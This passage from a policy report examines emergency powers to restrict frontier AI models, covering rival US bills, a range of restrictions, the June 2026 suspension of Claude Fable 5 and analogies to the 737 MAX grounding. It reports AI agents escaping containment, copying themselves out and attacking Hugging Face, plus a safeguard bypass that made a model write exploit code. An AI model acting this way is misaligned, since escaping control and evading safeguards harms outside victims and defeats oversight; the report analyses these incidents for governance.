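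The July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit state laws on outside audits but does not mention shutdown orders. California might therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose the auditors who would tell it when to do so. A court could also decide that the shutdown power conflicts with the federal procedure. The revised bill would avoid most of this problem by letting stricter state laws stand.

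It is unclear how the revision affects the federal trigger, because none of the changes that Lau and colleagues relay from Politico concerns emergency orders. If the sponsors have left those provisions unchanged, the Secretary would still act on a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and would not have to respond to a referral.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. In the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes a targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" suggests a narrower power than the FRONTIER Act's "present". Maloy mentions outside checks on developers' work, but the announcement does not connect these checks to the emergency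 authority. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so its wording could change.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | The outside auditor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Must refer within 72 hours of its determination |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Must report within 72 hours of completing its assessment |
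| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | None in triggering an order |
| California's recommendations | "Compelling evidence" that catastrophe is imminent or that people may well lose control of the model | State officials, with court review | Sends unredacted results to regulators |
| SAFE AI Act announcement | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not stated | Checks developers' work; no stated link to emergency orders |

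Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the November proposals for assuming that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. Regulators could address both points by running drills in which an auditor refers an imaginary danger and officials practise responding. A drill would quickly show, for example, whether the auditor could reach the Secretary's office by phone on a Sunday.

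### Acting before the danger is imminent

Fathom argues for milder tools that officials could use before a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose, for example, that an IVO reports that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent copying itself to an outside server. The developer can meet its deadlines by saying on time that it plans to do nothing. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to see whether anything has improved, but the statute provides no direct power to order the repair. Unless regulations filled that gap, officials would have to choose between another assessment and an emergency order.

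A middle step would help all three people considered earlier. A mistaken auditor would do less damage, because the developer might spend $2 million on unnecessary monitoring instead of losing its product for six weeks. An auditor worried about a client would find it easier to recommend a repair than a shutdown. An official who would never suspend a popular model might still sign an order to fix it. Developers might also tell their auditors more if less were at stake.

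If a developer's IVO judged its response inadequate, the Under Secretary could, for example, give the developer 14 days to make a specific repair. If the developer refused, officials could bar it from adding capabilities to the model until it complied. Senate negotiators discussed related ideas in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. President Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new rules for AI companies.

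Officials can also end up using mild powers to avoid hard decisions, as the Federal Reserve seems to have done at Silicon Valley Bank. A deadline for each step, after which officials must either close the matter or escalate it, would reduce this danger. Because mild powers do not require an emergency, officials would also use them far more often, perhaps to impose their own preferences on how companies build models. Limiting repair orders to problems that a licensed auditor has identified would make this less likely.

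Congress would also have to amend the July bill's rule that only the emergency section can authorise restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. On the broad reading of "present", almost any serious weakness is an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer told to repair its monitoring before adding new capabilities could then argue that the order was really an emergency order and unenforceable because the Secretary had not followed the emergency procedure. One sentence exempting repair orders from the rule would prevent that.

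## What an emergency order can restrict

Officials who judge a model dangerous usually have options besides leaving it alone or switching it off. They can speed up a review, order closer monitoring, disable one function or limit who may use the model. They can also withdraw it from the public, restrict the developer's own use, halt training or require the developer to secure the model's weights better. The right choice depends mainly on how the harm would reach people. In June 2026 the US government chose to limit who could use a model, and within hours that limit had become a worldwide withdrawal.

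### From closer review to a full halt

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early version of this range, listing five things a developer could do about a released model that turned out to be dangerous: block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper addresses developers with products already on the market, so its list leaves out internal use and training runs.

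In one scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which lets customers run agents almost without a break. Some of the agents soon help destabilise a small country's government, and others steal secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits. Limiting requests reduces the damage a model can do per hour while still letting most customers use it.

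The table extends the approach to the whole range of measures. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | Danger it mainly reduces | Speed | What it interrupts | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | A suspected fault that nobody has tested | Starts within a day; results take days | Almost nothing | See whether the results arrive |
| Closer monitoring | Misuse or misbehaviour that would go unnoticed | Hours if logs exist, otherwise weeks | Customers' privacy | Stage a harmless breach and see who notices |
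| Disabling a function | One route to harm, such as internet access | Minutes for a switch, weeks for a new filter | Legitimate work that needs the function | Try to use it |
| Limiting users | Misuse by people the developer has not vetted | Hours, if the developer knows its customers | Everyone outside the approved group | Inspect account records |
| Withdrawing public access | Misuse by any customer | Hours | All customers | Try to log in |
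| Restricting internal use | Escaping agents and misuse by staff | Minutes to hours | Research, including safety research | Inspect activity logs and computing records |
| Halting training | Escapes during training; a more dangerous successor | Hours | The next model | Inspect what the chips are running |
| Securing weights | Theft | Hours for stopgaps, months for a thorough job | Researchers' access to the model | Hire a team to attempt a theft |

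A priority review does not stop anything by itself, but it suits cases where officials have only a suspicion. Monitoring does not stop anything either, and it is more burdensome than it seems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this policy has real downsides with customers.

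Compliance is harder to check when an order restricts what a company does internally. Anyone can see whether a product is still on sale, but to check a ban on internal use, an inspector needs records of which jobs ran on which chips. Even then, a job labelled "testing" might be ordinary work. An auditor who already works inside the company and knows its systems would be a great help with these checks.

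Developers save copies of a model during training, so a developer ordered to halt a training run can later resume from the latest copy and loses only the work done since that copy was saved. The chips can run something else during the halt, so electricity use alone won't show whether the developer has obeyed.

Securing a model's weights limits who can copy them but not how the model is used. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief inside the network who can send out 1 gigabyte a second needs about 33 minutes to steal them. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, the theft takes about 2.3 days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing.

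### Published weights and internal copies

Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Each person who downloaded them has a complete copy that runs on their own machines without contacting the developer. They can retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on. An order could make the developer take down its download page, and might lead hosting companies to do the same, but existing copies would keep working. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. For the same reason, they advise developers to be careful about partners who hold copies of the weights.

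An emergency order is useful against an open model mainly before its weights are published. An auditor worried about a model's weapons knowledge should find out whether the developer plans to publish the weights, because a referral the day after publication could prevent very little.

Withdrawing a model from the public doesn't stop the developer from running it, because the developer still has the weights and the chips. OpenAI was running an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness.

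### Preparing the restriction in advance

How fast a developer can apply a restriction depends on what it has prepared beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up, based on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Preparation includes deciding who has the authority to withdraw a model, warning customers in their contracts that this could happen, and arranging a fallback for them. The AI Kill Switch Act would make part of this compulsory. Broadband Breakfast reports that officials would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems.

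China's Emergency Response Law follows a similar sequence of prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The government has used these four phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how TC260, a national standards committee, applied them to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

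A severity scale gives officials a way to match their response to the incident, which American law lacks. But Zhang and colleagues observe that Chinese rules so far mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes, and propose filling the gap with frontier safety policies. In these policies, a developer commits in advance to take specific precautions once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability.

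A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, already works roughly like this. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. Such lines reduce argument during an emergency if people agree which side a model is on, but METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that they often won't. Zhang and colleagues also concentrate on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so their proposal is less useful to an official who must decide immediately what to switch off.

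### Partial orders in the July bill

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce impose most of the possible restrictions. Under section 8(a)(3), an order can cover all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. It can target particular people, purposes or channels of access, and it can depend on whether specified safeguards or security measures are in place. The tests of GPT-6 Astra would support a narrow order to keep its classifiers on during cyber work, which this section would allow.

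If an order ties a ban to a safeguard, the ban stops applying once the developer restores the safeguard, and the company need not wait up to 14 days for the Secretary to decide on an application to lift it. But the developer might declare its own repair a success, so the order should specify a test, such as blocking 99 per cent of a set of dangerous requests held by the auditor, and who runs it.

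Section 8(d) prevents a developer from escaping an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any version made by altering the model's weights, whether through further training, merging with another model, or compression. It also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings.

Under these rules, an order that simply suspends "the model" would also suspend a version retrained to remove a dangerous behaviour, because that version is a modified model. Restricting the model only while the safeguard is missing avoids this. The rule on later models is also broad. If a developer had used the suspended model to write training examples for a small program that sorts customer complaints, the order, read literally, would cover that program even though it is harmless.

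The rule is narrow in other respects. It covers only models developed after the developer receives the order, so a successor model finished the week before would not be covered unless the Secretary named it. A competitor that had trained on the model's outputs would not be bound either, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them.

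The bill makes the Secretary lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, but it doesn't tell the Secretary to begin with the narrowest order that would work. Congress could apply the same test when an order is issued. The bill also requires a timetable for compliance but no plan for the people cut off, so Congress could make the Secretary consider customers who can't easily do without the model, such as hospitals.

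The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it. An order that halted only deployment would therefore let METR or a government laboratory keep testing. A broader order should explicitly exempt safety tests, because it might otherwise block the work needed before the order can be lifted.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

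Kahn (2026) reports that the department relied on national security export controls. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the order could reach people in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Fable 5 was unavailable within hours. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order as the administration's first requiring an AI company to restrict access to a model.

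The order formally restricted only users. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at login, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, which it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available. Inside the company, the order applied to foreign staff but not to Americans, a distinction unrelated to whether a model might misbehave.

The evidence came from Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses despite the safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models, including older and weaker ones of its own, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code.

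Most of what is public about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it look minor, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models. The July bill would not let Anthropic excuse its model by pointing to others, though the comparison would still be relevant to whether the bypass added a material risk. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk seems far-fetched on the published facts.

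No outside evaluator signed a finding of danger. Amazon's researchers had the skill to find the problem, but Amazon would hardly qualify as an independent auditor because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, later examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, officials would have benefited from consulting CAISI before acting.

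The government's public explanation was short. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared people could get around the guardrails, and a Commerce spokesman spoke of keeping America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". David Sacks, the president's adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass before the order. Anthropic's two statements don't mention being asked to fix it. If Sacks is right, the company passed up a chance to fix the problem, which the July bill would normally guarantee.

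There is a reasonable case for acting quickly, perhaps with a restriction lasting a few days. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and almost any human expert. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and on 12 June nobody in government could be sure how far the bypass reached. But running the same prompts on other models takes much less than 18 days, and a narrower order was probably available. Fable 5 already had filters that blocked suspicious cyber requests, so officials could have told Anthropic to block all cybersecurity work until it had fixed the bypass, and most customers would hardly have noticed.

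Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department let a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it first makes sense when the users are known and need it for defence. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. If each attempt still had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects that what gets through won't be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it could also ban an account long before the hundredth attempt.

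Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Some of these promises go well beyond closing one bypass. A company whose main product is off the market will agree to a great deal, and officials could use that to get things they have no power to demand. The July bill would limit such bargaining by requiring every order to state at the outset what would end it. However, officials must follow the bill's procedure only when they act because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary who cited national security in general terms, as the June letter did, might still be able to use export controls.

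### GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

Also in June, OpenAI appears to have limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of US companies at the government's request, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. This happened before a general release, so existing users lost no access. But a request is harder to challenge than an order, because it needs no legal basis or stated reasons and has no expiry date.

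The essay's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. Its author used to work in the Trump White House and contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan. The essay carries a disclaimer that it is not an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, which suggests a connection with one of the companies affected. The author accepts that the government's security fears are legitimate, but argues that developers learn how to make safeguards work partly by releasing models to the public.

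He predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. That was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 was back within weeks and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. His complaint about the missing standard has held up better, and Anthropic also observes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. Christopher Padilla held the export powers in question when he ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. He welcomed the return of Fable 5 but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox.

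President Trump's executive order of 2 June does not supply a standard, because its tests of models' cyber abilities are secret. The order disclaims any power to license models, but ten days later the administration used a different law to take Fable 5 off the market. Paubox reports that Lutnick afterwards said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Companies could reasonably have thought that they needed a licence.

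There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, because publishing a test of hacking skill would help developers train for it and might help attackers. There seems to be much less reason to hide the rules for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. In October the Federation of American Scientists found that there were still no public criteria, and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write some. The criteria determine who keeps access when officials limit a model to approved users. Without public criteria, a water company can't tell how to qualify, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring their friends.

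Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a public scale for the severity of bypasses. Each bypass would be scored on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first two. These are the right criteria, but the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to grade. An independent auditor should do the scoring in any case that might lead to an order.

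### Three dangers and the measures that fit them

When a released model's safeguards fail, the danger comes from how customers use it. The first step is to disable the affected function for everyone, or everyone except vetted users, and send those requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's new filter, for example, passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. An order tied to the safeguard can in practice lapse as soon as an independent tester confirms the repair. Officials should withdraw the whole model only if the failure is so general that no one can separate the dangerous requests from the rest, as with a universal bypass for weapons help.

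When an agent acts outside its permitted scope, the urgent task is to cut its network connections and cancel its passwords. Restricting customer access may be irrelevant. The developer should keep the logs and a copy of the agent's working files, because wiping everything would destroy the evidence of what it did and whether it left programs running elsewhere. If the escape happened during training, as OpenAI's did in September, that training run has to stop too. The agents can restart once the developer has contained them and an auditor has tried to get a harmless program out of the same environment. Banning all internal use of the model would be justified only if nobody could tell how the agent got out.

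Stolen weights are the hardest case because no order can restrict the thief's copy, which is the most dangerous one. Withdrawing the public version could make matters worse, because the thief would keep a powerful hacking tool while defenders lost theirs. Officials would do better to warn the likely victims and give defenders priority access, much as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 on 26 June.

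The July bill gives the Secretary no direct power over how a developer stores a model, but its clause on security measures could be used to regulate storage indirectly. If the Secretary could show that continued use or training presented an imminent catastrophic risk, an order could forbid both until the developer met specified security requirements. The order should cover any more capable model on the same network and last until a hired team has tried again to steal the weights and failed.

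## The costs of waiting and of acting in error

Officials who receive an auditor's warning can err by leaving a dangerous model running or by restricting a safe one. Each mistake harms different people, which helps explain why developers and the public often disagree about how fast officials should act.

### Who pays

| Mistake | Cost | Who mainly bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Harm during the delay | Outsiders who never accepted the risk | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) |
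| Waiting | Wider access to the model | People whom misuse would hurt | Fable 5 reaches hundreds of millions of people in three days, by Anthropic's account (June 2026) |
| Waiting | Irreversible release | Everyone, indefinitely | A developer publishes the weights the day before officials act (hypothetical) |
| False alarm | Lost services | Customers, and the developer through lost sales | Users lose Fable 5 for nearly three weeks (June 2026) |
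| False alarm | Delayed benefits | People who would have gained from the model's work | A drug project stops for six weeks (hypothetical) |
| False alarm | Weakened defences | Organisations that attackers target | Cyber defenders lose Mythos 5 for two weeks (June 2026) |
| False alarm | Competitive loss | The developer, its staff and its investors | A start-up's investors leave during a halt (hypothetical) |
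| False alarm | Less trust in later warnings | The victims of the next real danger | Officials set aside a correct referral (hypothetical) |

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, yet it suffered the attack. A developer that counts only its own losses will tend to wait too long to restrict its AI. The threat of lawsuits partly corrects this, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

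The risk from waiting can also rise suddenly. While a developer is testing a model internally, each day of delay adds roughly one more day of risk. Publishing the weights makes the risk permanent, so a day's delay before publication can matter more than a month's delay afterward.

The harm from losing a service depends on what people can use instead. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so most Fable 5 users could presumably carry on working with some loss of quality or speed. A hospital that had built its records system around one model might have had no substitute ready.

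Small developers are the most vulnerable to a halt in development. The opinion newsletter amuse on X argues that investors and engineers would leave a small company during a halt, so the company might gain nothing by winning its case later. The newsletter gives no figures, but the point is plausible, and emergency orders under the July bill could apply to such companies.

Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. An order that officials lift after ten days, with published reasons, probably damages the next auditor's credibility less than one that lasts for months and ends without explanation. Missing a real danger also damages trust, since people may stop believing officials who tell them a model is safe.

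### When a restriction pays

A simple rule can compare these costs. Call the probability that the model is dangerous *p*, and the loss it would be expected to cause during the period of the order, if it is dangerous, *L*. Without an order, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. An order that prevents a share *s* of the loss saves *p* × *s* × *L*. If the order costs *C*, it pays when:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

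An order is justified when the probability of danger exceeds the order's cost divided by *s* × *L*, the loss it would prevent if the danger were real. For example, an order that costs $20 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss is justified when the probability of danger is above 4 per cent.

The rule helps to assess the thresholds in the rival bills. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the company's approach lax, partly because officials could halt a model only over an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Whether that threshold is too high depends on how much the order would cost. If suspending a popular model cost $2 billion, preventing $1 billion of damage would not justify it even if the damage were certain. Nor would preventing 50 deaths, which comes to about $650 million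 at the roughly $13 million US transport officials assign to each prevented death. But an order to keep a filter switched on might cost $20 million, and would be worthwhile to prevent losses far below the draft's threshold.

The severity threshold needs to vary with how burdensome the measure is. A single high threshold protects developers from burdensome restrictions imposed in error, but it also blocks light precautions.

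The benefit of an order depends on the share of the loss it would prevent. Withdrawing public access would prevent almost none of the loss from stolen weights or from agents running inside the company. There is little direct evidence about how well halts would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about limits set by a third party that would trigger an immediate halt. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that such limits would be effective for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only 51 per cent agreed for harm to democratic processes. The survey assumed competent regulators and good execution, and only 7.9 per cent of the experts came from industry. It did not cover the costs of a halt.

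### A worked case

Suppose a model has failed one safety test, and the auditor puts the probability that it is dangerous at 24.6 per cent, as in the earlier example of a single positive result. If it is dangerous, it has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of causing a $100 billion loss, which can happen only once. Suspending it for 45 days, the longest a provisional order could last under the July bill, would cost $2 billion, or about $44 million a day. On day 10 the auditor will have the result of a second test, which detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones.

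All the numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes for now that the suspension works perfectly and that the developer has fixed any fault by day 45. Without that fix, the suspension would only postpone the loss. Officials can suspend the model throughout, wait for the second test, or suspend the model at once and lift the suspension if it passes that test.

A dangerous model has a 20.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster within 45 days (1 − 0.995⁴⁵). Without any order, the expected loss is 0.246 × 0.202 × $100 billion, or $4.97 billion. Suspending the model for all 45 days prevents this entire loss and costs $2 billion, for a net gain of $2.97 billion.

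If officials wait for the second test, they do nothing for ten days and then suspend the model only if the test is positive. A dangerous model has a 15.3 per cent chance of causing the disaster between day 11 and day 45. The test catches four in five dangerous models, so officials prevent an expected loss of 0.246 × 0.8 × 0.153 × $100 billion, or $3.01 billion.

The second test is positive in 23.5 per cent of cases (19.7 per cent because the model is dangerous, and 3.8 per cent by mistake). Suspending the model for the remaining 35 days costs $1.56 billion. The expected cost is therefore $0.36 billion, and the net gain is $2.65 billion.

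**Suspending at once and lifting after a negative result.** The first ten days of suspension cost $0.44 billion in every case. Continuing after a positive result adds the same expected $0.36 billion, for a total of about $0.81 billion when calculated from unrounded figures. The remaining danger comes from dangerous models that pass the second test, which happens in 4.9 per cent of cases. Each of these models has a 16.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the remaining 35 days, which makes the expected loss across all cases $0.79 billion. The policy therefore prevents $4.18 billion of the original $4.97 billion expected loss, for a net gain of $3.37 billion.

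Suspending at once and reviewing on day 10 is the best option because it prevents $1.16 billion more in expected losses than waiting does, at an added cost of $0.44 billion. With the second test, most safe models then avoid a long suspension. A safe model would be offline for about 12 days on average, compared with 45 if officials ignored the test.

Waiting is better if the possible loss or its daily probability is small enough. The table shows the net gain in billions of dollars, with everything else unchanged.

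| Loss | Daily chance if dangerous | Suspend throughout | Wait for second test | Suspend at once, lift after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 2.97 | 2.65 | **3.37** |
| $38 billion | 0.5% | −0.11 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| $20 billion | 0.5% | −1.01 | **0.24** | 0.03 |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | −0.92 | **0.31** | 0.10 |

If the daily chance is 0.5 per cent, waiting is better when the loss is below about $38 billion. Below about $12 billion, even a suspension after two positive tests costs more than it saves, and officials should look for a cheaper measure. If the loss is $100 billion, waiting is better when the daily chance is below about 0.18 per cent.

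The result also depends on the quality of the second test. If it shared the first test's faults and wrongly flagged half of the safe models, suspending at once and lifting the order after a negative result would gain only $2.84 billion, less than suspending throughout. A model that passed would still have an 11.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and continuing the suspension is worthwhile when that chance is above 9.7 per cent. With the better test, the chance is only 6.4 per cent, so officials should lift the order.

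Even under the best strategy, three out of four of the models officials suspend at the start will be safe. Many people would call that a failure, so officials would need to explain beforehand that they expect most early suspensions to end quickly.

### Limits of the rule

Nobody knows the probabilities that the rule needs, but officials can use it with rough estimates. In the worked case, suspending at once is better than waiting whenever the probability of danger is above about 9 per cent, so an auditor who put it between 15 and 40 per cent would not need a more precise figure.

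Disagreement about how common the danger is, however, can change the answer. The 24.6 per cent figure applies if 2 per cent of frontier models present the danger, but another competent auditor could easily estimate 0.5 per cent. In that case, a model that fails the first test has a 7.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, and waiting is the better choice.

The rule also works poorly when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion, the $2 billion suspension would be worth its cost at a probability of about 1 in 10,000. No existing test can distinguish that probability from 1 in a million, so anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could justify almost any order. Requiring specific evidence, such as enough to support a reasonable belief that the danger exists, prevents this, but it also means officials will sometimes leave a small chance of an enormous disaster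 unaddressed.

The risk of irreversible losses is a reason to act early, since officials can lift a suspension but cannot undo a mass killing. However, some effects of a suspension are irreversible too. If a start-up runs out of money in the fourth week, lifting the suspension in the sixth will not revive the company.

Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A $2 billion cost would be a nuisance if 200 million customers each lost $10, but could ruin a few thousand people who depended on the model for their income. The government could compensate a developer that cooperated and whose model proved safe. That would spread the cost more fairly and give developers less reason to hide bad results, though it might make officials reluctant to issue orders they would have to pay for.

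These are partly political judgements. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) is an early proposal, posted on a discussion forum, to have technical experts diagnose what happened and accountable officials decide which costs society should accept. Under that division, an auditor would estimate the probability of danger and the error rates of the tests, and the Secretary would decide how much disruption to accept. The proposal would also pause access to the affected part of the model, where possible, in the first hours while investigators check whether they can reproduce the behaviour.

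### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused automatic software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reminded pilots how to respond and waited for Boeing to change the software.

On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over its 30-year life, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Boeing was due to have a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

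The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* calls the decision gambling with the public's safety and points out that the estimate meant about one fatal crash every two years. But the estimate was for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and even by March 2019 there were only 387. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft, the estimate implied only about a 2 per cent chance of a crash, and four or five expected deaths, in the seven months before the fix.

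The error in the estimate was a more serious mistake than the decision to let the aircraft fly. If those numbers had been right, the decision would have been easier to defend, and a simple version of the rule might even have supported it, given the cost of grounding hundreds of aircraft for seven months.

The FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when the software misfired. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft, while FAA guidance expected a reaction within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. If one pilot in ten would have failed and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20 per cent, with roughly 45 expected deaths.

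The first crash was also evidence against the estimate. Boeing had delivered only about 240 of the aircraft by then. Even if all of them had flown since the model entered service in May 2017, the December estimate would have implied less than a 4 per cent chance of a crash by October 2018. The comparison is imperfect because pilots had received no specific warning during that period, but it should have made the FAA doubt its figures.

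Two days after the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that the analysis suggested a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. That is a daily chance of nearly 0.5 per cent, about the same as for the dangerous model in the worked case. It is also roughly 40 times the daily chance implied by the December estimate for a fleet of that size. The engineer never completed the analysis. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after many foreign regulators had done so.

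The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) later found that the FAA's method did not fully account for uncertainty when comparing its results with safety thresholds. A single figure such as 15.4 crashes can look more reliable than it is. An auditor of a frontier model should therefore show how the result changes if the most doubtful assumption is wrong by a factor of ten.

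Who sees the estimate also matters. The House investigators could not establish which of the FAA's senior leaders had known about it. The agency's head of aviation safety told them he was not familiar with the estimate's details, and in February 2019 he had described the first crash to members of Congress as a one-off. HSToday reports that the inspector general who oversees the FAA later urged the agency to document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. The Secretary of Commerce could likewise record the main estimates and assumptions behind each decision on a referral, including decisions to do nothing.

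The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The FAA knew how many aircraft were flying and understood the fault fairly well within weeks. Each crash could kill a few hundred people at most, whereas nobody can set such a limit for a frontier model. A grounded aircraft stays on the ground, but a thief might still have a copy of a suspended model. The FAA had already seen one fatal crash, while an AI auditor may have to act before any disaster.

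The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond in time. A developer might similarly claim that its staff would notice and stop 99 out of 100 escaping agents. An auditor should test that claim with surprise drills before relying on it. Officials should also distrust promised repair dates. The FAA did not let the 737 MAX carry passengers in the United States again until November 2020, 16 months after the fix was originally due.

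### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. Six recipients had developed blood clots in the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. The government's vaccine advisers met the next day, decided they knew too little to change their recommendation, and kept the pause while they gathered evidence, according to ASTHO, an association of state health officials.

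By the time the advisers met again on 23 April, doctors had confirmed 15 cases of the clotting syndrome, 12 of them involving clots in the brain, after nearly 8 million doses. Three of the patients had died. The advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning for women under 50. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*).

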